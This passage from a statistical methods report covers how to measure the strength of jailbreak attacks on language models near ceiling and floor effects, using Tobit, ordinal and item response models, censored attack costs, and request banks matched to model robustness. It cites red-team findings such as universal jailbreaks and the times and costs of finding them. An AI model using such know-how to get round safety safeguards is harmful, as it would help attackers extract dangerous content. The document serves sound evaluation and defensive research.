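| 10% | −15.3% | −44.2% | 1.1% |
| 20% | −27.5% | −60.8% | 2.8% |
| 30% | −39.4% | −71.9% | 4.1% |

Collecting more data can make the ordinary method more misleading. In some simulations, the true average stayed the same but the spread grew, which pushed more scores over the ceiling and lowered the observed average. With 30% of the "before" scores at the ceiling, the ordinary test gave a false positive in 46% of the data sets with 100 pairs and 99% of those with 500. The Tobit versions kept the false positive rate near the intended 5%. An attack that made responses more erratic, but no more harmful on average, could therefore appear to make the model safer.

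The correction can also change a conclusion in real data. Wang and Li compared how many of 12 words 96 young adults recalled on two occasions. 33% recalled all 12 on the first occasion and 42% did on the second. The ordinary estimate of the improvement was 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant, while the Tobit estimate was 0.38 words and just significant.

Tobit does well in the simulations because Wang and Li drew the true scores from a bell curve, as the model assumes. With real data, nobody can see whether true scores follow that curve above the ceiling, or whether any lie above it. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, distinguish a maximum that cuts off larger values from one that a quantity approaches but never reaches, as with the speed of light. If a response that fully answers a request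 can't be any more harmful, a grade of 10 is its true score. With 30% of grades at 10, Tobit would then overstate the average by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Tobit can also fail when groups start from different baselines, as weak and strong models do. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* simulated patients' well-being before and after surgery. The simple Tobit model worked only if well-being before surgery was unrelated to body mass index, as it would be in a randomised trial. Otherwise, its estimates made the benefit of surgery appear to depend on body mass index when it didn't. A multilevel version, which models each patient's scores together, removed the bias when there were three measurements per patient. With two, its estimates were nearly unbiased but its margins of error were too small. An attack test that grades one response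 to each request with the attack and one without it has only two measurements per request.

### Ordinal models and a dispute about a ceiling

Tobit also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, whereas an ordinal model assumes only that the grades are in the right order. The ordinal model places a cut-off for each grade on an unlimited scale. The logit of the probability of reaching a grade is the response's average position on that scale minus the grade's cut-off.

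Suppose two attacks each get at least partial help on all 100 requests, but one gets full instructions on 40 and the other on 80. If partial help counts as success, both attacks score 100%. An ordinal model can use the difference in full instructions, which is 1.8 logits. The model usually assumes that an attack shifts responses by the same amount at every cut-off between grades, which would be wrong for an attack that produces many half-answers and few complete ones.

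Ordinal models add little when the middle grades are rare. The judge in the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues graded valid responses from 1 to 5, but most grades were at the extremes, and an ordinal model left the rankings unchanged. The researchers therefore counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe and the rest as unsafe.

Psychologists have disagreed about how to tell whether a ceiling hid an effect. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a 2008 experiment by Schnall in which people judged moral wrongs less harshly after reading words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and Schnall blamed a ceiling, since many participants had given the maximum rating. Other researchers reanalysed the data using ranks, a Tobit model, or only the scores below the maximum, and still found no significant effect. One of them simulated the replication, including its ceiling, and found that a t-test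 would have detected the original effect 70% to 84% of the time.

A tester who suspects that a ceiling hid an attack's effect can run a similar simulation. The tester simulates an attack of known strength at the same baseline and counts how often the test would detect it.

Šimkovic and Träuble simulated standard statistical tests and found that bias and uncertainty generally grew as the ceiling became more severe. But in the worst cases, bias grew while uncertainty shrank. Transforming the scores helped if the transformation suited the data. Logits worked well for one kind of score with both an upper and a lower limit, and logarithms worked well for two kinds with only a lower limit. Šimkovic and Träuble recommend studying how a measure behaves near its limits before choosing a method.

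### Yes-or-no results and the choice of prior

Tobit needs some scores below the maximum to estimate the bell curve, so it doesn't work when the judge records only success or failure. Testers usually analyse such results with logistic regression, but if every request succeeds, the best-fitting logit is infinite.

Penalised regression avoids this by adding a penalty that grows as estimates become more extreme. Bayesian regression combines the data with a prior for the attack's strength. Penalising the square of the attack strength gives the same estimate as the peak of the Bayesian posterior distribution under a normal prior centred on zero.

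Suppose one tester thinks most attacks are weak and uses a prior with a standard deviation of 1 logit, while another allows for very strong attacks and uses a standard deviation of 5 logits. Both analyse the same two results. For simplicity, all requests are equally difficult and the testers know the baselines exactly.

| Baseline | Successes under attack | Estimated strength, narrow prior | Estimated strength, wide prior |
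|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 of 100 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 100 of 100 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The prior hardly affects the estimate in the middle of the scale but more than doubles it at the ceiling. The first tester would say that the attack was about equally strong in both cases, and the second that it was more than twice as strong in the second case. We can't tell from the 100 successes which tester is right.

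A common quick fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the results. This is also a prior, and it gives a third answer, 3.1. Panfilov and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they replaced 100% with 99%.

Testers could base the prior on the attack's strength against models far from the ceiling. That is reasonable if they only want a rough estimate for one more model, but circular if they want to know whether the attack works better on weak models than on strong ones, because the prior already assumes that its strength is similar across models.

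A prior can also affect how an analysis divides an effect between two terms. Zhang and colleagues used a horseshoe prior for the difficulty that a language adds to particular requests. This prior pulls most of the terms towards zero but lets a few stay large. On their second set of requests, it reduced the correlation between these terms and the ones shared by all requests to 0.18, from 0.35 with an ordinary bell-shaped prior. The cleaner separation is useful if languages affect most requests equally, which is an assumption built into the prior.

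Reporting a bound is less satisfying than reporting an estimate, but it avoids the choice of prior and shows which comparisons the data can support. In the second row of the table, the logit under attack is at least 3.5 and the baseline is 2.2, so the attack's strength is at least 1.3. If the same attack added between 0.4 and 1.0 logits on a strong model, it was stronger on the weak model. If it added between 1.5 and 2.5, the tester can't tell on which model it was stronger.

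### Testing item response theory on AI models

Item response models have the same problem with every request that nearly all AI models refuse or nearly all answer, and they are usually fitted to data from few AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well the method works under such conditions. They took realistic request properties and spreads of ability from six widely used tests of AI models, simulated responses under three versions of the item response formula, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods. They examined 18,000 conditions in all.

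The older methods could become too slow for large tests. Faster methods could give unreliable results for individual items and for the ranking of models, especially when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Safety studies often meet both conditions. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a fast method, variational inference, on 61 configurations that included one family much less safe than the rest. The simulations are a reason to check these results with a slower method, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

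Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their own estimates by dividing their models at random into two halves and fitting the two-parameter formula to each. From the first half they picked the 25 requests with the highest discrimination. They then looked at how much of that discrimination remained in the second half, and averaged the results over ten random divisions:

| Safety test | Retained without priors | Retained with priors |
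|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Much of the apparent sharpness was therefore due to chance. If every model above some level of robustness happens to refuse a request and every model below it complies, a steeper curve always fits better, and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Such a perfect split is more likely to occur by chance when there are few models. A tester who picks the requests with the highest estimated discrimination tends to pick those whose estimates were most inflated by chance.

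These errors affect estimates of attack strength, because the tester divides the shift in logits by the estimated discrimination. If an attack shifts a request by 3 logits and the estimated discrimination is 4, the attack's strength appears to be 0.75. If the true discrimination is only 38% of that estimate, or about 1.5, the strength is about 2.

The improvement with priors is encouraging but partly automatic, because the same prior pulls the estimates from both halves towards the same values. An extreme prior that forced every discrimination to equal 1 would score 100% on this check but remove all real differences between requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most estimates unchanged, which suggests that their priors were not this extreme.

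*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) includes a simple check on the formula. For each model, it counts how often the model does worse on an item that is easier for models overall than on a harder one. If this happens much more often than chance would produce, a single order of difficulty doesn't fit all the models. The paper also checks whether the Bayesian calculation has converged. This second check reveals little about ceilings, because a calculation can converge even when its answer comes almost entirely from the prior.

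### Repeated responses and response probabilities

Collecting several responses to each request measures its success rate more precisely without relying on a prior. A single response can't distinguish a request that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 95% of the time, but ten responses often can.

Zhang and colleagues simulated responses from models that differed in only one trait, then used principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation a single component explained. With one response per request, it explained only 24%, because random variation hid the pattern. That share rose to 73% with ten responses and above 85% with thirty. They chose ten for their study as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

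Repeating a request helps less near the ceiling. If a request succeeds 99.9% of the time, a test that sends it ten times will get ten successes about 99% of the time. Repetition also tests only one wording of the request. *Position* points out that most tests use only one phrasing of each question, although small changes in phrasing can alter a model's answers. Sending the same sentence thirty times therefore gives a tester less information about the underlying request than about that particular wording.

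Some models also output the probability of each possible next word. In a multiple-choice test, this gives the probability of choosing the correct option, which can reveal differences between models at the ceiling. For example, two models might choose the correct option every time, but one gives it a probability of 99% and the other 99.99%, which are 4.6 and 9.2 in logits.

Takayama and Shimizu fitted the two-parameter formula to a mixture of such probabilities and right-or-wrong answers. In their simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the estimates for test questions more than adding the same number of models with only right-or-wrong answers. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the simulations, which gave the probabilities less random variation. When they already had precise probabilities, adding noisier right-or-wrong answers with equal weight could make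 the estimates worse.

The method assumes that a model's reported probability equals, on average, how often it would give that answer. Takayama and Shimizu warn that this assumption may fail if one test uses the probability directly and another has the model reason first. Many commercial models don't report probabilities. The method is also harder to apply to attack tests, because compliance depends on the whole response. For some models it is easy to get the probability that a response begins with a refusal, but a model can begin politely and refuse later.

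### Time and cost until the first success

Almost every model may eventually comply if an attacker can keep trying, but the effort required can still vary. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, for every system they tested. These attacks got information nearly as accurate as a similar model would provide without safeguards, so attack success rates for all the systems would be close to the ceiling.

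The time experts needed to find an attack distinguished two systems, released six months apart, on which the final attacks for biological misuse requests worked about equally well. The attack on the first system took 10 minutes to find and relied on a publicly known weakness. The second system required a new attack, which took more than 7 hours to find, about 40 times as long. Effort also varied with the kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports times from the institute of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

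These times are rough measurements. If each came from a single search, and the expert had the same chance of success in every minute, the times for two equally robust systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. The times also depend on what the expert already knew. Someone who had never seen the public weakness would probably have needed longer than 10 minutes.

Another measure is cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using the leaderboard's automated tools would have to spend to find an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all the domains tested. The tools found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the announcement gives the cost of attacking them only as more than $14,000.

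This result is censored, because the search stopped before reaching the true value. Entering it as exactly $14,000 would make the two models look less robust than they may be, and leaving them out would remove the most robust models from the comparison. Attacking either model costs at least 240 times as much as attacking Grok 4.5, but it is unclear which of the two is more robust, because the search reached the budget limit for both.

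The same reasoning applies to counts of tries. Suppose that an attack gets up to 100 tries on each of ten requests. Six requests succeed, after 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 63 tries, and four never do. If every try has the same chance of success, the best estimate is the number of successes divided by all the tries, including the 400 that failed on the unbroken requests:

6 ÷ (140 + 400) = 1.1%

Leaving out the four unbroken requests would give 4.3%, almost four times as much. Counting them as successes on the last try would give 1.9%. Requests differ in difficulty, so a proper analysis lets the chance of success vary between them, but it still treats the unbroken ones the same way.

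Counting tries still can't separate two attacks that both succeed on the first try for every request, because each has a count of 1. Measuring time and tries therefore helps most when an attack usually needs several attempts.

### Whether robustness is the right quantity

Even a perfect estimate of robustness, θ, may not answer the tester's question. *Position* objects that researchers who move from average scores to item response theory change their definition of ability, often without saying so. A tester who replaces an attack success rate with a shift in θ therefore corrects for a ceiling but also estimates a different quantity.

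The paper responds that averages also rest on a theory, one that treats every request as equally informative and every deviation from the true score as random error. It argues that no such theory is simply correct, so researchers should state and justify the one they use.

Averages can also misrank models that face different requests. In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) simulated eight cybersecurity products tested against six kinds of threat, with a third of the results missing. One weak product faced only easy threats. The ranking by average score correlated 0.81 with the true ranking, while the two-parameter formula recovered the true ranking exactly. In another simulation, with no missing results, both methods recovered it exactly. Kang generated all the data from the two-parameter formula, so the simulations can't show how well the formula would work if real models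 didn't follow it.

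## Matching harmful requests to the robustness of the model

A tester can avoid most ceiling effects by giving each model requests that it sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Weak and strong models then get different requests, so the tester needs a bank of requests rated for difficulty on a single scale. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) built such a bank in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. Their system measures models rather than attacks, but most of the steps are the same.

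### Building and calibrating the bank

The tester must first define in writing what counts as harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a test specification that lists the categories to cover, the minimum number of items in each, the intended spread of difficulty and the rules for judging a response. The request bank also needs harmless requests that look harmful, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise seem robust. People should check every request against the definition before any model answers it. Otherwise, when models often answer a request, testers can't tell whether it is a difficult test or is harmless.

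Next, the tester sends the requests, without any attack, to a panel of models that vary widely in robustness. Wang and colleagues used nine models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters and collected 40 responses per request from each. They kept a request if at least one model handled it safely between 20% and 80% of the time. That left 293 requests in their harmful-request category, which alone account for more than 100,000 responses.

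Wang and colleagues made their requests harder by combining them with techniques from a list of 397 known jailbreak methods, so each request's measured difficulty includes the strength of those techniques. A request bank for measuring attacks needs difficulties for the plain requests, or the baseline will already contain an attack. The tester should also keep some requests that every model in the panel refuses, since an attack may bring their success rates into a useful range.

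Wang and colleagues used a small panel of nine models. When they refitted the harmful-request difficulties with each model left out in turn, the order of the requests barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.992. The typical difficulty estimate shifted by 0.12 logits, but about one in twenty shifted by more than 0.44. Across their four categories, the typical shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as random variation in the responses would produce, so the estimates depend partly on which models are in the panel.

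*Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites a warning that even 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item properties well. As recommended, it simulates responses from the fitted formula and checks whether refitting recovers the values that produced them. A tester can run the same check before relying on a bank of requests.

The tester then screens the calibrated requests for DIF between model families and rereads any with low discrimination. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many low-discrimination questions in capability tests had the wrong answer marked as correct. In a safety bank, low discrimination may similarly mean that a request is ambiguous or that the judge scores it inconsistently.

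### Testing a new model

A tester can place a new model on the scale with adaptive testing, repeatedly sending the most informative request and updating the estimate of the model's robustness. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests 30 to 50 items per model. With 40 well-matched requests of discrimination 1, the standard error of the robustness estimate would be about 0.32.

The best requests for measuring an attack have a difficulty slightly below the model's robustness. If a request's difficulty b is θ − δ/2, its plain version is δ/2 below the model's robustness θ and its attacked version is δ/2 above it, and neither is close to the floor or ceiling. The tester doesn't know δ in advance but can estimate it roughly with a small pilot.

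The tester now sends the chosen requests with and without the attack, using the same judge, settings and number of tries, and collects new responses to both versions. Let p be the compliance rate without the attack and q the rate with it. If the requests have similar difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the estimate of δ is logit(q) − logit(p). With n requests in each condition, its standard error is

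SE = √(1/(n × p(1 − p)) + 1/(n × q(1 − q)))

Errors in the difficulties largely cancel, because each request has the same difficulty b with and without the attack. The difficulties matter mainly for choosing which requests to use.

Matching creates a new problem because two models may answer entirely different requests. If an attack works better on subtle requests than on blunt ones, and the more robust model gets the subtle ones, the attack will look stronger on that model. Every model should also answer a shared set of anchor requests, with and without the attack. If the attack's strength differs between models on their matched requests but not on the anchors, the difference in requests is a likely explanation.

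### A worked example

Suppose an attack has a strength of 1 and every request has a discrimination of 1. The tester wants to measure the attack to a standard error of 0.3 on each of two models, a weak one with a robustness of −2 and a strong one with a robustness of 2.

| Requests | Model | Plain | Under attack | Rise in points | Requests needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both, b = 0 | Weak | 88% | 95% | 7 | 352 |
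| Same for both, b = 0 | Strong | 12% | 27% | 15 | 162 |
| Matched, b = −2.5 | Weak | 38% | 62% | 24 | 95 |
| Matched, b = 1.5 | Strong | 38% | 62% | 24 | 95 |

The attack raises compliance by twice as many percentage points on the strong model as on the weak one when both receive the same requests, but by the same amount when the requests are matched to each model's robustness. The weak model needs more shared requests than the strong one because the attack pushes it further towards the ceiling.

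These figures treat the plain and attacked responses as independent. The ratio of changed pairs, which doesn't require the requests to be equally difficult, needs slightly more data. With shared requests, it needs about 364 pairs for the weak model and 174 for the strong one. With matched requests, it needs about 107 pairs for each.

The matching need not be exact. If the requests were one logit easier or harder than the ideal, the comparison would need only about 29% more of them. An error of 0.3 in the model's robustness would put the plain compliance rate between 31% and 45%, which still leaves plenty of room for it to rise or fall.

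With a standard error of 0.3, a tester can show that an attack of strength 1 works, but can't closely compare its strength on two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 between the models, the tester would need about 530 matched requests per condition on each model.

The anchors are also less informative than the matched requests, because no request is close to the robustness of both models. With 50 anchors at b = 0, the standard errors of the attack's strength would be about 0.8 on the weak model and 0.5 on the strong one. The two strengths would have to differ by about 1.9 before the anchors alone revealed a difference, so a smaller inconsistency between the models would go unnoticed. It would take about 257 anchors to compare the models as precisely as the two sets of 95 matched requests do.

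Matching saves 324 requests per condition in this example, far fewer than the responses needed to calibrate a bank. Spagliardi and colleagues similarly recommend their own short tests for repeated or expensive evaluations, but not necessarily for a single small one. A tester with one attack and two models might do better to send more requests instead of calibrating a bank, unless several teams can share it.

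### Why one refusal is a poor filter

An easier way to leave room for an attack to raise the compliance rate is to send each request to the model once and apply the attack only to those it refuses. The baseline compliance rate then appears to be zero for every model. But a single refusal is partly luck, and the model may well comply if asked again.

Suppose that half the requests in a set have a difficulty of −3 and half a difficulty of 0. The tester gives them to the weak and strong models from the example, keeps what each model refuses once, and runs the attack of strength 1:

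| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests kept | 43% | 94% |
| Share of the kept requests that are easy | 86% | 53% |
| Baseline the tester assumes | 0% | 0% |
| Compliance if asked again without an attack | 35% | 6% |
| Compliance under attack | 56% | 14% |

The attack appears four times as successful on the weak model, although it is equally strong on both. Even a useless attack would appear to succeed on 35% of the weak model's requests and 6% of the strong model's. This is due to regression to the mean, in which requests selected for an unusually good result tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. The filter also gives the two models different mixtures of easy and hard requests, with no common scale to adjust for the difference.

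*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that responses flipped between refusal and compliance at a rate of 7.8% at the least random setting and 19.4% at a more random one. It estimates that classifying prompts based on a single response each gets 7.6% of them wrong.

A stricter filter that requires ten refusals in a row would also remove nearly all the best requests and push the test towards the floor. A request that the model answers 38% of the time is close to ideal for measuring an attack of strength 1, but it has less than a 1% chance of passing this filter.

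Collecting new baseline responses after filtering the requests gets rid of the false zero, but each model is still tested on different requests, and there is no common scale for comparing the results. Choosing requests by how difficult they are for other models avoids both problems.

Even a search for requests that a model answers safely about half the time can select ones that are unusual for that model. Wang and colleagues ran such a search on each of the nine models in their panel. On the harmful requests it found for a small DeepSeek model, the fitted formula predicted safe responses 83% of the time on average, instead of the intended 50%. Much of that gap probably arises because the search found requests that this model answered safely less often than its general robustness would suggest. For most of the other models, the predicted rate was between 47% and 63%.

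### Evidence on adaptive and fixed short tests

Two studies have checked whether item response theory can shorten safety tests. Both measured how well a small selection of requests reproduced the full test's results for models left out of the calibration, but they did not measure the strength of an attack.

Spagliardi and colleagues compared adaptive selection, which gives each model its own requests, with a fixed selection that minimises the average standard error across the calibration models. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits, each with ten held-out models. The last three columns give the rank correlation with the full test:

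| Test | Requests used | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

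Random requests did slightly better than adaptively selected ones on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random requests were enough for a correlation of 0.90. On AIR-Bench, adaptive selection had a large advantage at first, but it had almost disappeared by about 50 requests. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few requests with high discrimination. Adaptive selection uses them up quickly, and a larger random sample also includes many of them.

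Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern with more models. Ten adaptively chosen requests predicted full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 requests, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight tests. They also built a fixed test of 25 requests for each of their three factors. For refusal strictness, its error was about a quarter lower than that of random requests (0.047 against 0.062), but for contextual harm the two errors were almost the same (0.065 against 0.067).

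Random samples have an advantage in these comparisons because the goal is to estimate the average or ranking on the full test, and a random sample's average is an unbiased estimate of the full average. A tester measuring an attack has a different goal, and a random sample from a saturated test is also saturated. These results are therefore at most weak evidence against matching, but they don't show that it works for attacks either. The main support for matching is the arithmetic in the worked example, which assumes that the formula is right.

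Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive tests when efficiency matters most and fixed tests when comparability and simplicity matter more. Attack studies could combine the two by preparing a few fixed tests of different difficulty. If the tests were two logits apart, no model within their range would be more than one logit from the nearest test, so imperfect matching would require at most about 29% more requests. Three such tests would cover six logits, and models that took the same test could be compared on identical requests.

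### Linking old and new requests

A bank needs new requests from time to time, and their difficulties must be measured on the same scale as those of the old requests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that either common items or common test-takers can link the new requests to the old scale. Common test-takers are much easier to arrange with AI models than with people, because the same model can answer every set of requests. However, this method works only while the old models remain available and unchanged.

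When the link uses common requests, the tester calibrates the new set together with some requests from the old bank, called anchors. In the simplest case, the tester subtracts each anchor's new difficulty from its old one, averages the differences, and adds the average to all the new difficulties and robustness estimates. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 across 25 anchors, the standard error of the link is 0.5/√25, or 0.1. Any error in the link shifts every new value by the same amount, so testing more requests on one model won't reduce it.

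*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that a valid comparison doesn't require anchors to keep exactly the same difficulty, which would be unrealistic anyway. But the link is an estimate, so later results have to account for its uncertainty.

An error in the scale's unit changes the measured strength of an attack, but an error in its zero point doesn't. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared two versions of a measure of how long a task AI models can complete, using seven models with results on both. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of 1 between models on the old version became about 1.2 on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If a safety scale stretched by that much, an attack with a strength of 1 would appear to have a strength of 1.2, even though the attack hadn't changed.

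The same paper estimates that detecting a 10% change of unit would take roughly 23 to 31 common models, if their noise and spread were similar to those in its data. It recommends choosing the common models or items in advance, from across the range of scores and from several model families. A handful of models that happen to have been run on both tests is not enough.

### Objections and replies

The difficulty of a request is different from the severity of its harm, so a request for an insulting poem could easily be more difficult than one for a nerve agent. Even robust models may comply with a request because the harm is mild. Matching therefore tends to give the most robust models the least dangerous requests, and an attack that works on those may fail on the most dangerous ones.

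The tester can reduce this problem by rating severity separately and matching difficulty within each level. If the most severe level has no requests in the right range, the tester should report a bound for that level rather than assume that the strength measured on milder requests applies. A judge that grades responses on a scale would also help, since Spagliardi and colleagues note that labeling each response only safe or unsafe discards information about severity.

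Requests in the middle range may also be ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 requests in MultiJail, the main set in their multilingual study, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details for online purchases. If models always answered those 45 requests, the average success rate would rise only six-sevenths as much as the rate on the other 270. A matched test could contain a larger share of such requests, because models often disagree about borderline cases.

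Human review before calibration is the main safeguard, and the harmless lookalikes are another. If a model treats the harmful requests and the lookalikes the same way, the test may be measuring general caution. Some dangerous requests are ambiguous by design, so removing every request that reviewers disagree on would exclude too much. The tester can report the results with and without the disputed requests.

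The bank may contain no suitable requests for the most robust models. Three of the five new models that Wang and colleagues tested on harmful requests were more robust than any model in their panel. The most extreme was Falcon-H1R-7B, with an estimated robustness of 3.60 using the full bank, compared with a range of −0.76 to 1.05 in the panel. After a search added 47 usable requests near Falcon's 50% point, the estimate fell to 3.28.

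The second estimate had a reported standard error of 0.03, about a tenth of the change. That error leaves out uncertainty in the difficulties, which is large here because the new requests have to be calibrated on the panel, and even the panel's most robust model would handle a request of difficulty 3.3 safely only about 10% of the time. Adding harder requests to a bank therefore also requires adding more robust models to the panel.

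The added requests also used jailbreak techniques, so they can't supply a plain baseline. But they suggest a way to compare attacks on models that refuse every plain request. Suppose a model's robustness exceeds the difficulty of a set of requests by four logits. A reference attack of strength 3.5 would bring compliance to 38%, and another of strength 4.5 would bring it to 62%. The tester could then measure the difference of 1 between the attacks precisely, but could only put a bound on how strong either attack is compared with no attack. The method may not be able to do more than this for the safest models.

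The difficulties of requests in a bank can go out of date because developers may train their models on those requests, deliberately or not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which detect harmful content, and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public tests. It suggests that the guardrail models' training data may have included public test prompts, although the new prompts could also have been harder. The result may also not apply to chat models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their short tests may not stay informative for future models.

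Evaluators can partly address this by keeping the anchors and some other requests private and replacing public ones in batches. If a new model handles public requests more safely than private ones of the same estimated difficulty, it may have been trained on the public set. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the work, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes holding requests back, giving verified researchers access, and publishing after a fixed delay. Sending private requests to a commercial model still reveals them to its developer.

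Finally, a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the model will comply with harmful requests, and a matched test doesn't measure that. In the worked example, the attack raises compliance from 38% to 62% for both the weak and strong models, although the weak one is far more dangerous. The tester should therefore also report compliance on a fixed set of requests, with and without the attack, weighted by likely use or severity of harm. The fitted formula can predict those rates from θ, b and δ, but measuring them directly avoids relying on the formula.

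### What to report

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* asks testers to publish the content of each item, the test conditions, the responses and the scores. For attack success rates, Stanford AIMS Lab adds the rule for combining tries, the judge's agreement with people for each model and attack, an audit of the requests, and intervals that include the judge's error. A study that matches requests to models also has to describe its bank and how it chose from it. At a minimum, readers need the following:

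| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Definition of harm | The written definition, who reviewed the requests and how many they rejected |
| Requests | The text or a way to apply for access, with each request's category, severity, difficulty and standard error |
| Calibration panel | The models and their versions, the number of responses per request, the formula and any priors |
| Checks on the bank | DIF results, recovery of simulated values, and changes when each model is left out |
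| Model under test | Its version and settings, its robustness with a standard error, and whether that lies within the panel's range |
| Selection | The rule for choosing requests, and confirmation that the baseline comes from new responses |
| Attack | Its settings, and the number of tries with and without it |
| Judge | Error rates for each model, separately for plain and attacked responses |
| Matched results | Both compliance rates, the number of changes in each direction, and δ with an interval, or a bound at the ceiling or floor |
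| Anchors | How many there were, δ estimated from them alone, and the error of any link to an older bank |
| Fixed set | Compliance with and without the attack on requests that are the same for every model |
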